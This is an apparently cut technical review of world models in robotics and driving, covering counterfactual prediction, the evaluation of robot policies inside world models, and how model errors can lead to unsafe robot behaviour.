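Even a perfect answer to an intervention question averages over hidden conditions. A robot can do no better before it acts, but the average can mislead someone investigating an accident afterwards. Suppose a robot pushed a cup hard and the cup tipped over. If gentle pushes succeed 90% of the time, the hard push looks like the cause. But if this cup had a cracked base, a gentle push might have tipped it too.

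Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, express the difference as a regret:

R = max over a of E[ J(a) − J(executed action) ]

J is the score an action earns, and E averages over the hidden conditions that fit what happened. R is positive if another available action would have done better on average, and zero if none would have. Without this distinction, a policy that learns from failures may learn to avoid a sensible action because of one cracked cup. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists incident analysis, safety audits and liability assessment as further uses.

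### What the recorded outcome adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers of driving models often present answers to intervention questions as counterfactuals. In their main example, a car approaches an intersection and a red car pulls out of a side street. An investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the video up to the point where the actions differ, along with the new action. Zhang and colleagues call the result a direct prediction:

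p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H) dw

The counterfactual also uses the rest of the recording:

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H, F⁺) dw

- Y is the video that follows the history, and Y_a′ is the video that would have followed under the alternative action a′.
- H is the history before the actions differ.
- F⁺ is the recording of what happened next under the original action.
- w is the state of the world, including things the history doesn't show, such as a car about to leave the side street.
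- p(Y | w, a′) is the probability of a video given that world and that action. It is the same in both formulas.
- p(w | H) is how probable each world is given only the history, and p(w | H, F⁺) is how probable it is once the outcome is known.

The integral averages the forecasts for all possible worlds, weighted by their probability. If a car pulls out in 20% of episodes with this history, direct prediction should show a car in about 20% of its videos. But a car did pull out in the recording, so nearly every counterfactual video should include it. Better training would bring the direct prediction closer to 20%, which is still wrong for this episode.

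*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals as replaying the same world with one decision changed. Its three steps are to infer the hidden circumstances from the outcome (*abduction*), replace the decision (*action*), and work out the consequences in the same circumstances (*prediction*).

### The driving test

Zhang and colleagues obtained the correct counterfactuals by replaying scenes in the driving simulator CARLA with only the action changed. They built 186 cases in which another vehicle pulls out, cuts in or brakes. They ran each case three times: with the original action, with an alternative action (speeding up, slowing down or stopping), and with the same alternative action but without the other vehicle's manoeuvre. Each clip has 1.5 seconds of history, and the model predicts the next second.

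The test covered two publicly released driving models, Vista and DrivingWorld. A prediction scores 1 if it matches the correct replay, 0 if it matches the replay without the manoeuvre, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

To use the recorded outcome, the team estimated the depth of each pixel in the frames after the actions diverged, converted the pixels into coloured points in space, and redrew them from where the camera would have been under the other action. The world model then filled in the areas that the recording didn't show. Neither model needed further training.

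| Model | Direct prediction | Redrawn recording, gaps from direct prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Almost all of the gain comes from redrawing the recording. The world model's final pass mainly improves the picture, reducing Vista's LPIPS distance from the correct video (0.195 to 0.169). When the team used footage from a different episode with a similar manoeuvre, the score was still 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, although the LPIPS distance rose sharply. A high score therefore shows that a suitable vehicle appears, but not that the video reproduces this particular episode.

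The method also relies on the other vehicles following a fixed script, so a different action changes little except the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues note that a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slower car would, over longer periods, wrongly keep walking in the redrawn footage. The problem is worse for a robot pushing a cup, because the cup's path depends on the push from the start and can't be copied from the recording.

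### Why more recordings may not settle it

When the action changes the cup's path, a model has to infer how the same cup would respond to a different push. Ordinary recordings can't fully determine that response, as an example with two imaginary kitchens shows.

In the first kitchen, half the cups are top-heavy and tip when pushed from either side, and the other half never tip. In the second kitchen, every cup has a hidden weight on one side. Half of them tip only when pushed from the left, and the other half only when pushed from the right. The cups look identical, and the robot pushes each cup once.

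In both kitchens, a push from either side tips 50% of the cups, so the recordings have the same statistics however many the developer collects. But whenever a push from one side tips a cup, a push from the other side would also have tipped it in the first kitchen and would have left it upright in the second.

Researchers call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that the data don't determine the answer. The proof in *Counterfactual World Models* compares two systems, each with a hidden number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action a produces the outcome U in both systems. Action a′ produces U in the first system and 1 − U in the second. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both systems, but if a produced 0.2, a′ would have produced 0.2 in the first system and 0.8 in the second.

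A video generator can reproduce the distribution of videos for every action exactly and still give the wrong counterfactual, even when it reuses the same starting noise for both actions. The paper proves that the noise can correspond to different hidden conditions under different actions without changing any of those distributions.

The ambiguity affects safety decisions as well as blame. Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary data don't determine how often switching actions causes harm. In the first kitchen, switching from a left push to a right push never tips a cup that would have stayed upright, but in the second it does so half the time.

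The developer could tell the kitchens apart if the robot could stand each cup up again and push it from the other side. Without such paired trials, the developer needs a simulator or an assumption about the physics.

### A simple correction and what it assumes

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes adding the model's predicted difference between two actions to the outcome that was observed:

ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a)

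Here z is the observed outcome, μ(a) is the model's average prediction for the original action, μ(a′) is its average prediction for the alternative, and ẑ(a′) is the estimated counterfactual.

Suppose a model predicts that a cup slides 10 cm under push A and 15 cm under push B. In one episode, push A moves it only 6 cm. How far would push B have moved it?

| Method | Calculation | Answer for push B |
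|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | Uses only the model's average | 15 cm |
| Additive correction | 6 + (15 − 10) | 11 cm |
| True answer if hidden friction scales the distance | 15 × (6 / 10) | 9 cm |

The correction assumes that whatever left the cup 4 cm short under push A would also leave it 4 cm short under push B. That would be right if someone had bumped the table and shifted the cup back by 4 cm. But the distance an object slides after a push is inversely proportional to friction, so friction that cuts 10 cm to 6 cm under push A would also cut 15 cm to 9 cm under push B.

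In this case, the correction is off by 2 cm and direct prediction by 6 cm, so the correction helps even though its assumption is false. But it makes the estimate worse if the alternative is an equally strong push in the opposite direction, with a predicted movement of −10 cm. With the same friction, the true movement is −6 cm. The correction gives 6 + (−10 − 10) = −14 cm, which is off by 8 cm, compared with 4 cm for the direct prediction.

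The paper measures this risk with an interaction ratio:

ρ = Var( Y(a′) − Y(a) ) / Var( Y(a′) )

Y(a) is the outcome of action a, and Var is the variance over hidden conditions. The numerator measures how much the effect of switching actions varies between episodes. If the average predictions are exact, the correction beats the best forecast that ignores the outcome only when ρ is below 1. In the friction example, ρ is 5² / 15² ≈ 0.11 for push B and 20² / 10² = 4 for the opposite push.

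Many physical systems have a small ρ over short periods. When a boat's motor and a hidden current act as separate forces, each moves the boat by an amount roughly proportional to the time step h. Each changes the other's effect only by changing where the boat is, and this interaction is proportional to h². The bound on ρ is therefore proportional to h² too, so halving a short time step cuts the bound to about a quarter. The argument fails when a worn motor delivers only part of each command, or when a small disturbance determines whether a gripper touches the cup.

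Ordinary recordings can sometimes reveal a large ρ. In the friction example, outcomes vary 1.5 times as much under push B as under push A, which a purely additive disturbance would not cause. But ρ can be large even when outcomes vary equally, as in the example with U and 1 − U, where ρ is 4.

### Tests on simulated machines

*Counterfactual World Models* tested the correction in simulators of several machines, including a robot hand, a robot arm and an underwater vehicle. It trained predictors on features from frozen image encoders, using about 8,000 episodes per simulator by default. Each test ran the original action and three alternatives from the same state with the same hidden disturbance. Training didn't use the outcomes of the alternatives.

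The table shows the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explains. A negative figure means the method did worse than always guessing the average outcome. The predictor in the middle column uses the true simulator and its full starting state but has no information about which disturbance occurred.

| Test | Learned predictor alone | True simulator, disturbance unknown | Learned predictor with correction |
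|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, arm, ball in a cup, carried liquid | 38–46% | 49–51% | 86–96% |
| Underwater vehicle | Under 52% | 52% | 71–74% |
| Underwater vehicle, 16 times the data | Under 52% | 52% | 90–94% |
| Hand with a hidden load | 39–40% | 50% | 87–89% |
| Hand whose motor error scales with the command | 41–42% | About 50% | −13% to −12% |

In the first row, the corrected predictor beats the true simulator because the observed outcome contains information about the disturbance that the starting state doesn't. When the team substituted an outcome from a different disturbance, the explained share fell to between −15% and 6%. In the last row, the correction fails, as predicted, because the disturbance multiplies the command.

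Contact caused another failure. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, the correction explained between −44% and 6% of the variation in the block's velocity, compared with 20% to 39% without it. These figures use exact averages from the simulator, so a better-trained predictor would not solve the problem.

The results in the table also depend on converting image features into physical quantities, such as positions and angles, before applying the correction, and this conversion requires some labelled frames. Without the conversion, the correction still explained 73% to 94% in the first row's tests, but it failed on raw pixels. On a simulated boat, adding the difference between two predicted images left a dark imprint and a blurred second boat, because changing pixel brightness doesn't move an object. A developer therefore can't apply the formula directly to a video generator's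 frames.

In another test, a planner had to find the action that would have reached a goal in the episode that had just finished, and the team checked its choice by replaying the episode. The planner succeeded in 35% to 69% of episodes with the correction and 9% to 25% without it. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14% to 23%. Applying the correction to later actions helped when the same fault persisted, but reduced success by 4 to 15 percentage points when there was no disturbance.

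### Inferring the hidden physics

In the friction example, *WhatIf* would estimate the friction itself. Its model infers hidden properties such as mass and friction, along with any random disturbance, from the observed outcome. For each candidate action, it then builds a graph of which objects would affect one another and predicts the result under the same inferred conditions. If it inferred the friction correctly from the 6 cm slide, it would predict 9 cm for push B. It could also represent a contact that happens under one action but not another, which the additive correction handles badly.

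Yang and colleagues add a round-trip check to training to make the inferred conditions independent of the action. The model predicts the result of an alternative action, infers the hidden conditions from that prediction, and must recover the original outcome. This check can expose an inconsistent model, but an accurate model of either imaginary kitchen would pass. The method therefore depends on the structure its designers chose, unless paired simulator runs provide the missing information.

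Yang and colleagues plan to copy a simulator's state, run alternative actions from it with the same random seed, and measure how often the model's chosen action would have turned a failed episode into a success and how often switching actions makes the outcome worse. They have not reported any results.

Training a policy can require less certainty about counterfactuals than explaining one accident does. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual outcomes as a baseline for judging whether an action was good or merely lucky. It proves that the training update is correct on average if the counterfactuals are exact and come from a system with the right outcome distribution for every action. A developer could therefore use either kitchen, although one might make training noisier.

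Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly generated obstacles. They used a diffusion world model to work backwards from the actual next frame to the noise that would have produced it, then generated a new frame from that noise with a different action. The error in the obstacles' appearance was 2.34, compared with 9.57 when the model generated the future without reusing the noise. Policies trained with these counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for a similar method using ordinary predictions, but the ordinary method's results varied so much over 15 training runs that this difference could be due to chance.

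### Have open-weight robot models passed such a test?

None of these studies tests Cosmos 3, DreamDojo or another widely used open-weight robot model on what would have happened in an observed episode under a different action. Vista and DrivingWorld are public, but they are driving models, and the alternative actions in their test mostly changed the camera's view. *Counterfactual World Models* uses public image encoders with predictors that its researchers trained.

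Some benchmarks with similar names test predictions about interventions. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video models on 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair start from the same real image but differ in one physical detail, such as whether a robot presses gently or hard. The models never receive a recorded outcome, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can predict how a recorded episode would have gone differently. Cosmos-Predict2 with 2 billion parameters scored 32.9%, Wan2.2 with 5 billion scored 28.4%, and the best closed model, Grok Imagine, scored 51.7%. When the prompts differed only in an object's mass, 7.4% of the video pairs ended with the correct difference.

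The chain-reaction benchmark by Li and colleagues, discussed earlier, also contains 2,832 variants, each with its own simulated outcome. The variants remove, move or resize an object, or change its mass, but none changes a robot's action.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose changing the action partway through a video the model generated, while reusing the noise stored from the original run. This avoids having to infer the noise, but the method applies only to episodes the model generated, not to real ones. So far they have demonstrated it only in a small grid world.

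A test on a real robot would need a hidden condition that stays the same between attempts. For example, a researcher could fix an unseen weight inside a cup, record the result of one push, and give that recording to the model. The researcher would then return the cup to its starting position, try a different push, and compare the result with the model's prediction for that push. Small differences in the cup's position would limit the test's precision, especially for pushes that almost tip it.

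## Can a robot's control policy be tested inside a world model?

A developer choosing between two policies needs to know how often each would succeed over many attempts. Measuring this on a real robot is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt and be ready to stop the arm. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Testing in a world model requires neither a robot nor a hand-built scene, so a developer could try a policy in a new kitchen using only photographs of it.

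### The policy and the model take turns

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developer supplies the opening camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate".
2. The policy chooses a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model generates the images that should follow.
4. The policy receives the newest images and chooses again, until a time limit.
5. A judge scores the finished video.

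This is a *closed loop* because the policy reacts to each new observation. A closed loop is harder for the world model to simulate than a fixed list of actions. If the model draws the cup two centimetres too far to the left, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the model then has to generate images that show the result of that reach.

Many policies also need joint readings, which a video model doesn't produce. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) computes them by adding up the joint movements that the policy commands. The policy therefore receives readings that follow its commands exactly, even when a table would have stopped a real arm.

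The judge of each video can be a person, a vision-language model (VLM) or a small classifier trained to recognize a finished task. People are too slow to judge thousands of videos, so most studies use software for the final count.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a developer has tested K policies both in the real world and in the world model. Let sᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and ŝᵢ its success rate in the world model. Researchers use four measures to compare the two sets of rates.

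**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ (sᵢ − m)(ŝᵢ − m̂) / √( Σ (sᵢ − m)² · Σ (ŝᵢ − m̂)² )

Here m is the average real rate and m̂ is the average predicted rate. The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when the two rates have no linear relationship.

**Spearman correlation** applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

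**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between ŝᵢ and sᵢ.

**Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)** measures how badly a world model misranks policies. Each policy is compared with every other policy that the world model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and the largest gap in real-world performance among those pairs is recorded. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so confusing two nearly equal policies raises MMRV only slightly.

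The next table compares two imaginary world models on three policies that really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time.

| Predicted rates | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 65%, 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 points |
| 20%, 62%, 58% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 13.3 points | 8 points |

The first model has perfect correlations and identifies the best policy, but its rates are far too high. The second model's rates are much closer on average, but they would lead the developer to choose the wrong policy.

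### The strongest results

Two of the strongest studies take their real-robot results from RoboArena, the blind comparison in which a policy based on Cosmos 3 Nano once ranked first. Several laboratories take part, all using the type of robot arm used to record DROID. For each comparison, an evaluator chooses a scene and a task, then scores two policies. A leaderboard combines the results. The tasks and rooms vary much more than they would in a single laboratory.

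Jeon and colleagues trained a world model on DROID and ran eight RoboArena policies inside it, starting from the opening images of real RoboArena episodes. The 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each took about 100 hours of H100 processor time to simulate about 35 hours of robot time, so one processor runs slower than a real robot. Testing in the world model saves time because many rollouts can run at once and nobody has to reset the table.

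GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5 using one frame per second. A completed task got 5, and an approach to the right object got 2. If the video broke down after the gripper reached the object, for example because the cup dissolved, the policy still got 3 or 4. This rule was meant to avoid penalizing the policy for the world model's mistakes, but it also gave credit for grasps that might have failed.

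These progress scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. When Jeon and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. Spearman correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922, but with eight policies this drop corresponds to about two extra swaps between neighbours in the ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the Pearson correlations were 0.944 for progress and 0.876 for task completion.

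*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested six RoboArena policies in HF-WM, a world model built on Cosmos 3 Nano. It used 90 sessions that all six policies had attempted, and GPT-5 judged success. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and a mean absolute error of 2.4 percentage points. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success, which gives an MMRV of (1/90) / 6 ≈ 0.002.

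However, this was not a closed-loop test, because HF-WM received the actions that each policy had already taken on the real robot. Those actions contain clues about the outcome. For example, a policy that has missed the cup may open its gripper and try again, while one that has grasped it moves on to the plate. The method also saves no robot time, because someone has to run the policy on a robot to get the actions.

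*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran a true closed loop but compared the results with the LIBERO physics simulator, not real robots. The test used eight versions of one type of policy and 300 starting states. A trained classifier checked every generated frame, and an attempt counted as a success if any frame passed. For comparison, the study repeated the test with a public version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on LIBERO.

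| World model | Reference | Policies | Closed loop | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, progress score | RoboArena | 8 | Yes | 0.989 | 0.970 | – |
| RoboWorld, success rate | RoboArena | 8 | Yes | 0.901 | 0.922 | – |
| HF-WM | RoboArena | 6 | No | 0.983 | 0.956 | 2.4 points |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO simulator | 8 | Yes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.8 points |
| Fine-tuned Wan2.2 | LIBERO simulator | 8 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8.3 points |

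Runway has reported a correlation of 0.95 for its own world model.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Correlation can't detect a constant optimism bias. If a world model shows a share b of failures as successes, and b is the same for every policy, the apparent success rate, s + b(1 − s), is a linear function of the true rate s. The Pearson correlation between the two rates is therefore exactly 1 for any b below 100%. If b is 90%, policies with true success rates of 40% and 80% appear to succeed 94% and 98% of the time. Their order is still right, but confirming a four-point gap takes far more rollouts than confirming a 40-point gap.

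Six or eight policies are also a small sample. The standard way to put an interval around a correlation is to convert it to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3). For r = 0.95 and six policies, z is 1.83 and the 95% interval is 1.83 ± 1.13. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.94 to 0.998 for RoboWorld's progress score, 0.54 to 0.98 for its success rate and 0.84 to 0.998 for HF-WM. It treats the policies as a random sample with roughly bell-shaped scores, which they are not, so the intervals are only a guide.

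The choice of policies matters as well. If a model's errors are unrelated to the true rates, the correlation should be about

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates and e that of the errors. With errors of five points, policies that spread by 20 points give a correlation of 0.97, and policies that spread by three points give 0.51. Davies and colleagues deliberately chose policies of clearly different competence, with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in the simulator. A developer comparing two checkpoints from the same week of training is closer to the three-point case, and a published correlation of 0.99 says little about that choice.

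### Which video scores identify a good evaluator?

Running policies in a loop takes a lot of resources, so a quick automatic score for picking out the best world models for this job would be useful. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, WMBench, to look for one. It contains 2,989 recorded episodes over eight kinds of task, about half from people operating the robot and half from policies that sometimes failed.

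More than 100 teams entered world models in a public challenge based on this data. Ma and colleagues sampled 324,000 rollout segments from the entries. A complete attempt consists of 20 to 30 segments, so there were between about 11,000 and 16,000 complete attempts. Three people scored each one against the real robot's attempt:

| Score | Same outcome as the real robot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Accurate, with realistic contact |
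| 2 | Yes | Distorted or physically wrong |
| 1 | No | Stable, and the arm mostly follows its commands |
| 0 | No | Collapsed |

They then calculated how well various automatic measures track this score across the entries.

| Automatic measure | What it checks | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspectivity | Depth, lighting and overlap look plausible | 0.86 |
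| Instruction following | The video shows the requested task | 0.84 |
| Semantic alignment | Text descriptions of the real and generated videos match | 0.11 |
| Interaction quality | A VLM judge finds contact and force plausible | −0.11 |
| Photometric consistency | Textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background consistency | The scene stays stable | −0.45 |

Ma and colleagues explain the last two figures with the example of a frozen video, which has a perfectly stable background but ignores every action, so it is useless for testing a policy. This explanation is incomplete because their versions of both measures already penalize videos that barely move. Either the penalty is too weak or something else is involved. The VLM judge's ratings of interaction quality were no help, which is more worrying for robotics because contact often decides whether a grasp succeeds.

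The paper's abstract and its first finding seem to conflict. According to the abstract, long rollouts that follow the actions matter most in an evaluator, not short-term realism, but the first finding is that visual and geometric fidelity are the best predictors of the score.

Part of the explanation is that the score itself rewards good video, so a measure of visual quality is bound to correlate with it to some extent. Suppose model A makes clean videos and gets 60% of outcomes right, while model B makes distorted videos and gets 80% right. A averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and B averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so B scores lower even though it is the better evaluator.

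The two statements can also be compatible. Over a long closed-loop attempt, objects keep their appearance only if the model hasn't drifted, so subject consistency partly measures stability over time. Ma and colleagues support the emphasis on long rollouts with a separate 40-second test. Over the first eight seconds, the general video models all had a PSNR between 13.4 and 14.5 decibels, so a short clip would not have separated them. By the last eight, SVD had fallen to 6.9 and Wan2.2 to 10.1, while Cosmos-Predict2.5 was still at 12.8. But this test measures only the images, not how often the drift changed a policy's result. The team could settle the matter by correlating each measure with agreement on the outcome alone.

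Even that would be an imperfect target, because the scorers compare each imagined attempt with a single real one. A perfect world model would lose points whenever the opening image leaves the outcome uncertain, as it would with picture scores. Comparing success rates over many attempts avoids this problem.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model to replace the human scorers. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because scores of 1 and 2 are only one level apart but mean opposite things about the outcome.

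### Action input and memory

The team used its experiments to design GigaWorld-1. The first compared ways of feeding actions to a small Wan2.1 model, which was scored on how closely the arm followed the reference path, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.158 without any action input and only 0.162 when it received actions as tokens through cross-attention. With an image of the planned gripper pose, it scored 0.257 when the image entered through a side network and 0.353 when the team joined the image directly to the noisy video latents.

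In the WorldEcho experiments described earlier, drawing the planned path gave little benefit, and separate adjustments in each block of the network worked best. Ma and colleagues didn't test such adjustments, so the two studies don't establish a single best method. Both found that how the action is fed into the model can change the path error by a factor of two or the path score by even more.

The second experiment added memory. The model permanently keeps the first frame and stores the rest of its history at three time scales, with recent frames in the most detail. Memory raised PSNR over the last eight seconds of a 40-second rollout from 13.4 to 17.4 decibels. The gain was already more than five decibels in the first eight seconds, and it narrowed later.

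A test by Davies and colleagues better isolates the role of the first frame because it keeps total memory size fixed. On simulated episodes of one to nearly two minutes, a memory holding only recent frames ended at 13.0 decibels. Reserving three of its 21 slots for the opening scene raised this to 18.4, and also using some of the remaining slots for a sparse record of the middle raised it to 21.0. In a policy test, the choice of which frames to keep could determine whether a cup hidden behind the arm is still there when the arm moves away.

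GigaWorld-1 combines the drawn action input with the memory. Its published gain of 14.9% is the larger GigaWorld-1 model's lead over Wan2.2 in the average quality score reported earlier for public video models (0.683 against 0.595). The lead over Cosmos-Predict2.5 is 11.6%. Neither figure measures agreement with real robots, and one of the six measures in the average, semantic alignment, hardly tracks the human score.

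The more relevant test ran policies in a closed loop on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring fries into a container. The policies' success rates in GigaWorld-1 were closer to the real ones than their success rates in three challenge entries. Ma and colleagues show this in charts but don't give a correlation.

### How the tests go wrong

In that closed-loop test, the challenge entries often showed success after actions that had failed on the real robot. DreamTrue's developers tried to reduce this kind of error by training on altered actions, as described earlier, and Tu and colleagues used a similar approach for HF-WM.

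A world model can also be too hard on good policies. In the PrimeSim study, the fine-tuned Wan2.2 under-rated the three strongest policies:

| Success in the simulator | Success in fine-tuned Wan2.2 |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy ranked last of the three, even though the correlation over all eight policies was 0.91. A developer using this ranking to choose which policy to release would have picked a worse one.

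Fast sampling, which uses fewer denoising steps to make large tests practical, can also introduce errors. When Jeon and colleagues cut the Ctrl-World model from 50 steps to four, its Fréchet video distance rose from 190 to 530 (lower is better). Their own model stayed near 200 with four steps because they trained it on the same four-step schedule, using context frames that the model itself had partly denoised. They also mixed in real frames. If all the context came from the model, the training video would show the result of an action taken from a slightly different position than the one in the context, and the model would learn to follow actions less closely.

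In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed the autoencoder instead. They trained it to produce latents that are easy to predict from the previous latent and the action but can still be decoded into accurate images. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation between policy results in the world model and in real trials by up to 0.45. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard model's correlation in that case was at most 0.55, far below the figures in the table of strong results. The new latents generally helped more when the model used few sampling steps, so fast, few-step sampling needs a separate check against real trials.

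The judge also makes errors. GPT-4o scored about 100 RoboWorld videos one point higher on average than people did on the five-point scale, and it sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. Like optimism bias, this overrating could change the ranking if it differs between policies. For example, GPT-4o might overrate a policy that hovers near the cup more than one that knocks it over.

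### Which decisions can such a test support?

The evidence supports using a world model to narrow down candidate policies. A developer with eight policies could run them all in the model and test the best three on a real robot. This should work when the policies' performance differs by clearly more than the model's usual error and the policies tend to fail in similar ways. GigaAI uses GigaWorld-1 to test policies internally.

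A few real trials can help correct the predicted rates. In the imaginary example, the predicted rates of 50%, 65% and 80% each equal 35 points plus 0.75 times the real rate. A new policy with a predicted rate of 71% would therefore have an estimated real rate of 48%. The correction holds only if the model misses the new policy's failures about as often as it missed those of the first three policies.

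That condition is least likely to hold when the new policy was trained inside the same world model, because the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors. Davies and colleagues ran an initial test of this. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning in PrimeSim, a policy's success rate in the LIBERO simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's own estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. Training had not inflated the estimate, but the training was short and the reference was again a simulator.

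None of these studies justify certifying a success rate without real trials. Even PrimeSim's estimate was off by as much as seven points for one policy, and a developer can't know in advance which policy will have the largest error. The real rates are also uncertain. A rate of 50% measured over 90 sessions has a margin of about ten points either way, so HF-WM's error of 2.4 points shows only how closely it matched those particular sessions.

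Jeon and colleagues suggest that their method could allow safe testing before a robot enters dangerous places. They edited RoboArena images to look like a spacecraft, a nuclear facility, a mine and five other settings, then ran the policies in those settings inside the world model. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which is based on results from ordinary rooms. Nobody tested the robots in such dangerous places, so the high correlation could mean either that the setting doesn't affect the ranking or that the world model fails to reproduce its effect.

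There is less evidence that world models can predict accident rates, because all these studies scored task success or progress and none counted accidents. On a real robot, 3,000 independent trials without an accident would show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000. The same number of accident-free rollouts in a world model supports that conclusion only if accidents occur as often in the model as in reality. If they occur half as often, the limit doubles to about one in 500. For rare accidents, developers have few recordings from which to estimate how much the model undercounts.

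## How can a world model's errors make a robot unsafe?

A world model's error becomes a safety problem when it changes what a robot does or what its developer decides. Many errors do neither. For example, a model can draw a tablecloth in the wrong colour without affecting the robot's choice of action. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plan the robot selects or how much clearance it expects to have.

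### From a hidden hand to a collision

The survey follows errors through six stages, and its first example is a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. One such case would be a robot arm clearing a kitchen table while a person's hand rests behind a cereal box.

1. **Data and observations.** The camera films the hand going behind the box and then can't see it. The training recordings contain few hands, because people kept theirs away from the moving arm.
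2. **State and memory.** The frames that show the hand drop out of the model's memory, so its internal state no longer includes a hand.
3. **Dynamics.** The model predicts that the arm can pass behind the box without touching anything, which would be correct if the hand weren't there.
4. **Planning.** The route behind the box is the shortest and has no predicted collision, so the planner selects it.
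5. **Action.** The arm moves. The hand comes back into view when the gripper is 12 cm away, too late for the arm to stop.
6. **Feedback.** The robot logs the episode, and the developer trains the next model on the log. If an emergency stop cut the movement short but the log lists the full planned movement, the next model learns the wrong effect for that command.

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which a safety-relevant error occurred. Here that stage is memory, because the camera had recorded the hand correctly. If the hand had never been in view, the failure would be one of observation, and if the planner had ignored a predicted collision, it would be one of planning. The collision looks the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs the robot's images, internal states, rejected plans and executed commands to tell them apart. Few of the surveyed experiments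 trace a memory error to its effect on a working robot, so the six stages describe how harm could arise rather than how known accidents happened.

### Planning, practice and testing

The missing hand can cause harm in three ways, depending on how the developer uses the model. If a planner uses the model while the robot is running, the arm may hit the hand on its next movement, although each new camera image gives the planner a chance to correct the mistake.

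A policy trained inside the world model may learn that reaching behind boxes never has bad consequences. The robot can then show the same behaviour when it runs the policy without the world model. Correcting the world model later doesn't help until the developer retrains the policy.

A model used only for testing never sends commands to a robot, but its errors can still lead a developer to install an unsafe policy on many robots. For example, a policy that reaches behind boxes will pass the test if the hand vanishes from every rollout. Optimism bias can also cause a false pass. The risk is greatest when the policy was also trained in that model.

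### Why planning seeks out errors

A planner compares many possible plans and selects the one with the best predicted result. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it, so choosing the highest score also favours plans that the model greatly overrates.

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and their scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Any one error has a 99.3% chance of being below 2.46σ. The chance that all 100 are below it is 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%, so the largest error exceeds 2.46σ about half the time. Its average is

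E[largest error] = σ ∫ x · 100 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.51σ

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x.

For example, suppose all 100 plans would pass 4 cm from a person's hand, and the model's clearance predictions have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The largest predicted clearance will be about 9 cm. If a safety rule requires a predicted clearance of 8 cm, at least one plan will meet it about 90% of the time, although none would actually stay 8 cm from the hand.

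The effect is smaller when the plans differ in quality, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a good plan. If the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the selected plan is overrated by about 2.51σ² / √(σ² + τ²), or about 1.8σ when τ equals σ. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effect further.

A planner can steer its search towards actions whose outcomes the world model predicts less accurately. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimizing a sequence of actions can lead the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its predictions are poor. The errors then accumulate over the rollout.

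*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect on three publicly released world models. One of the planners tested searches much as V-JEPA 2-AC does, but it draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The researchers executed the current plan in a simulator after every round.

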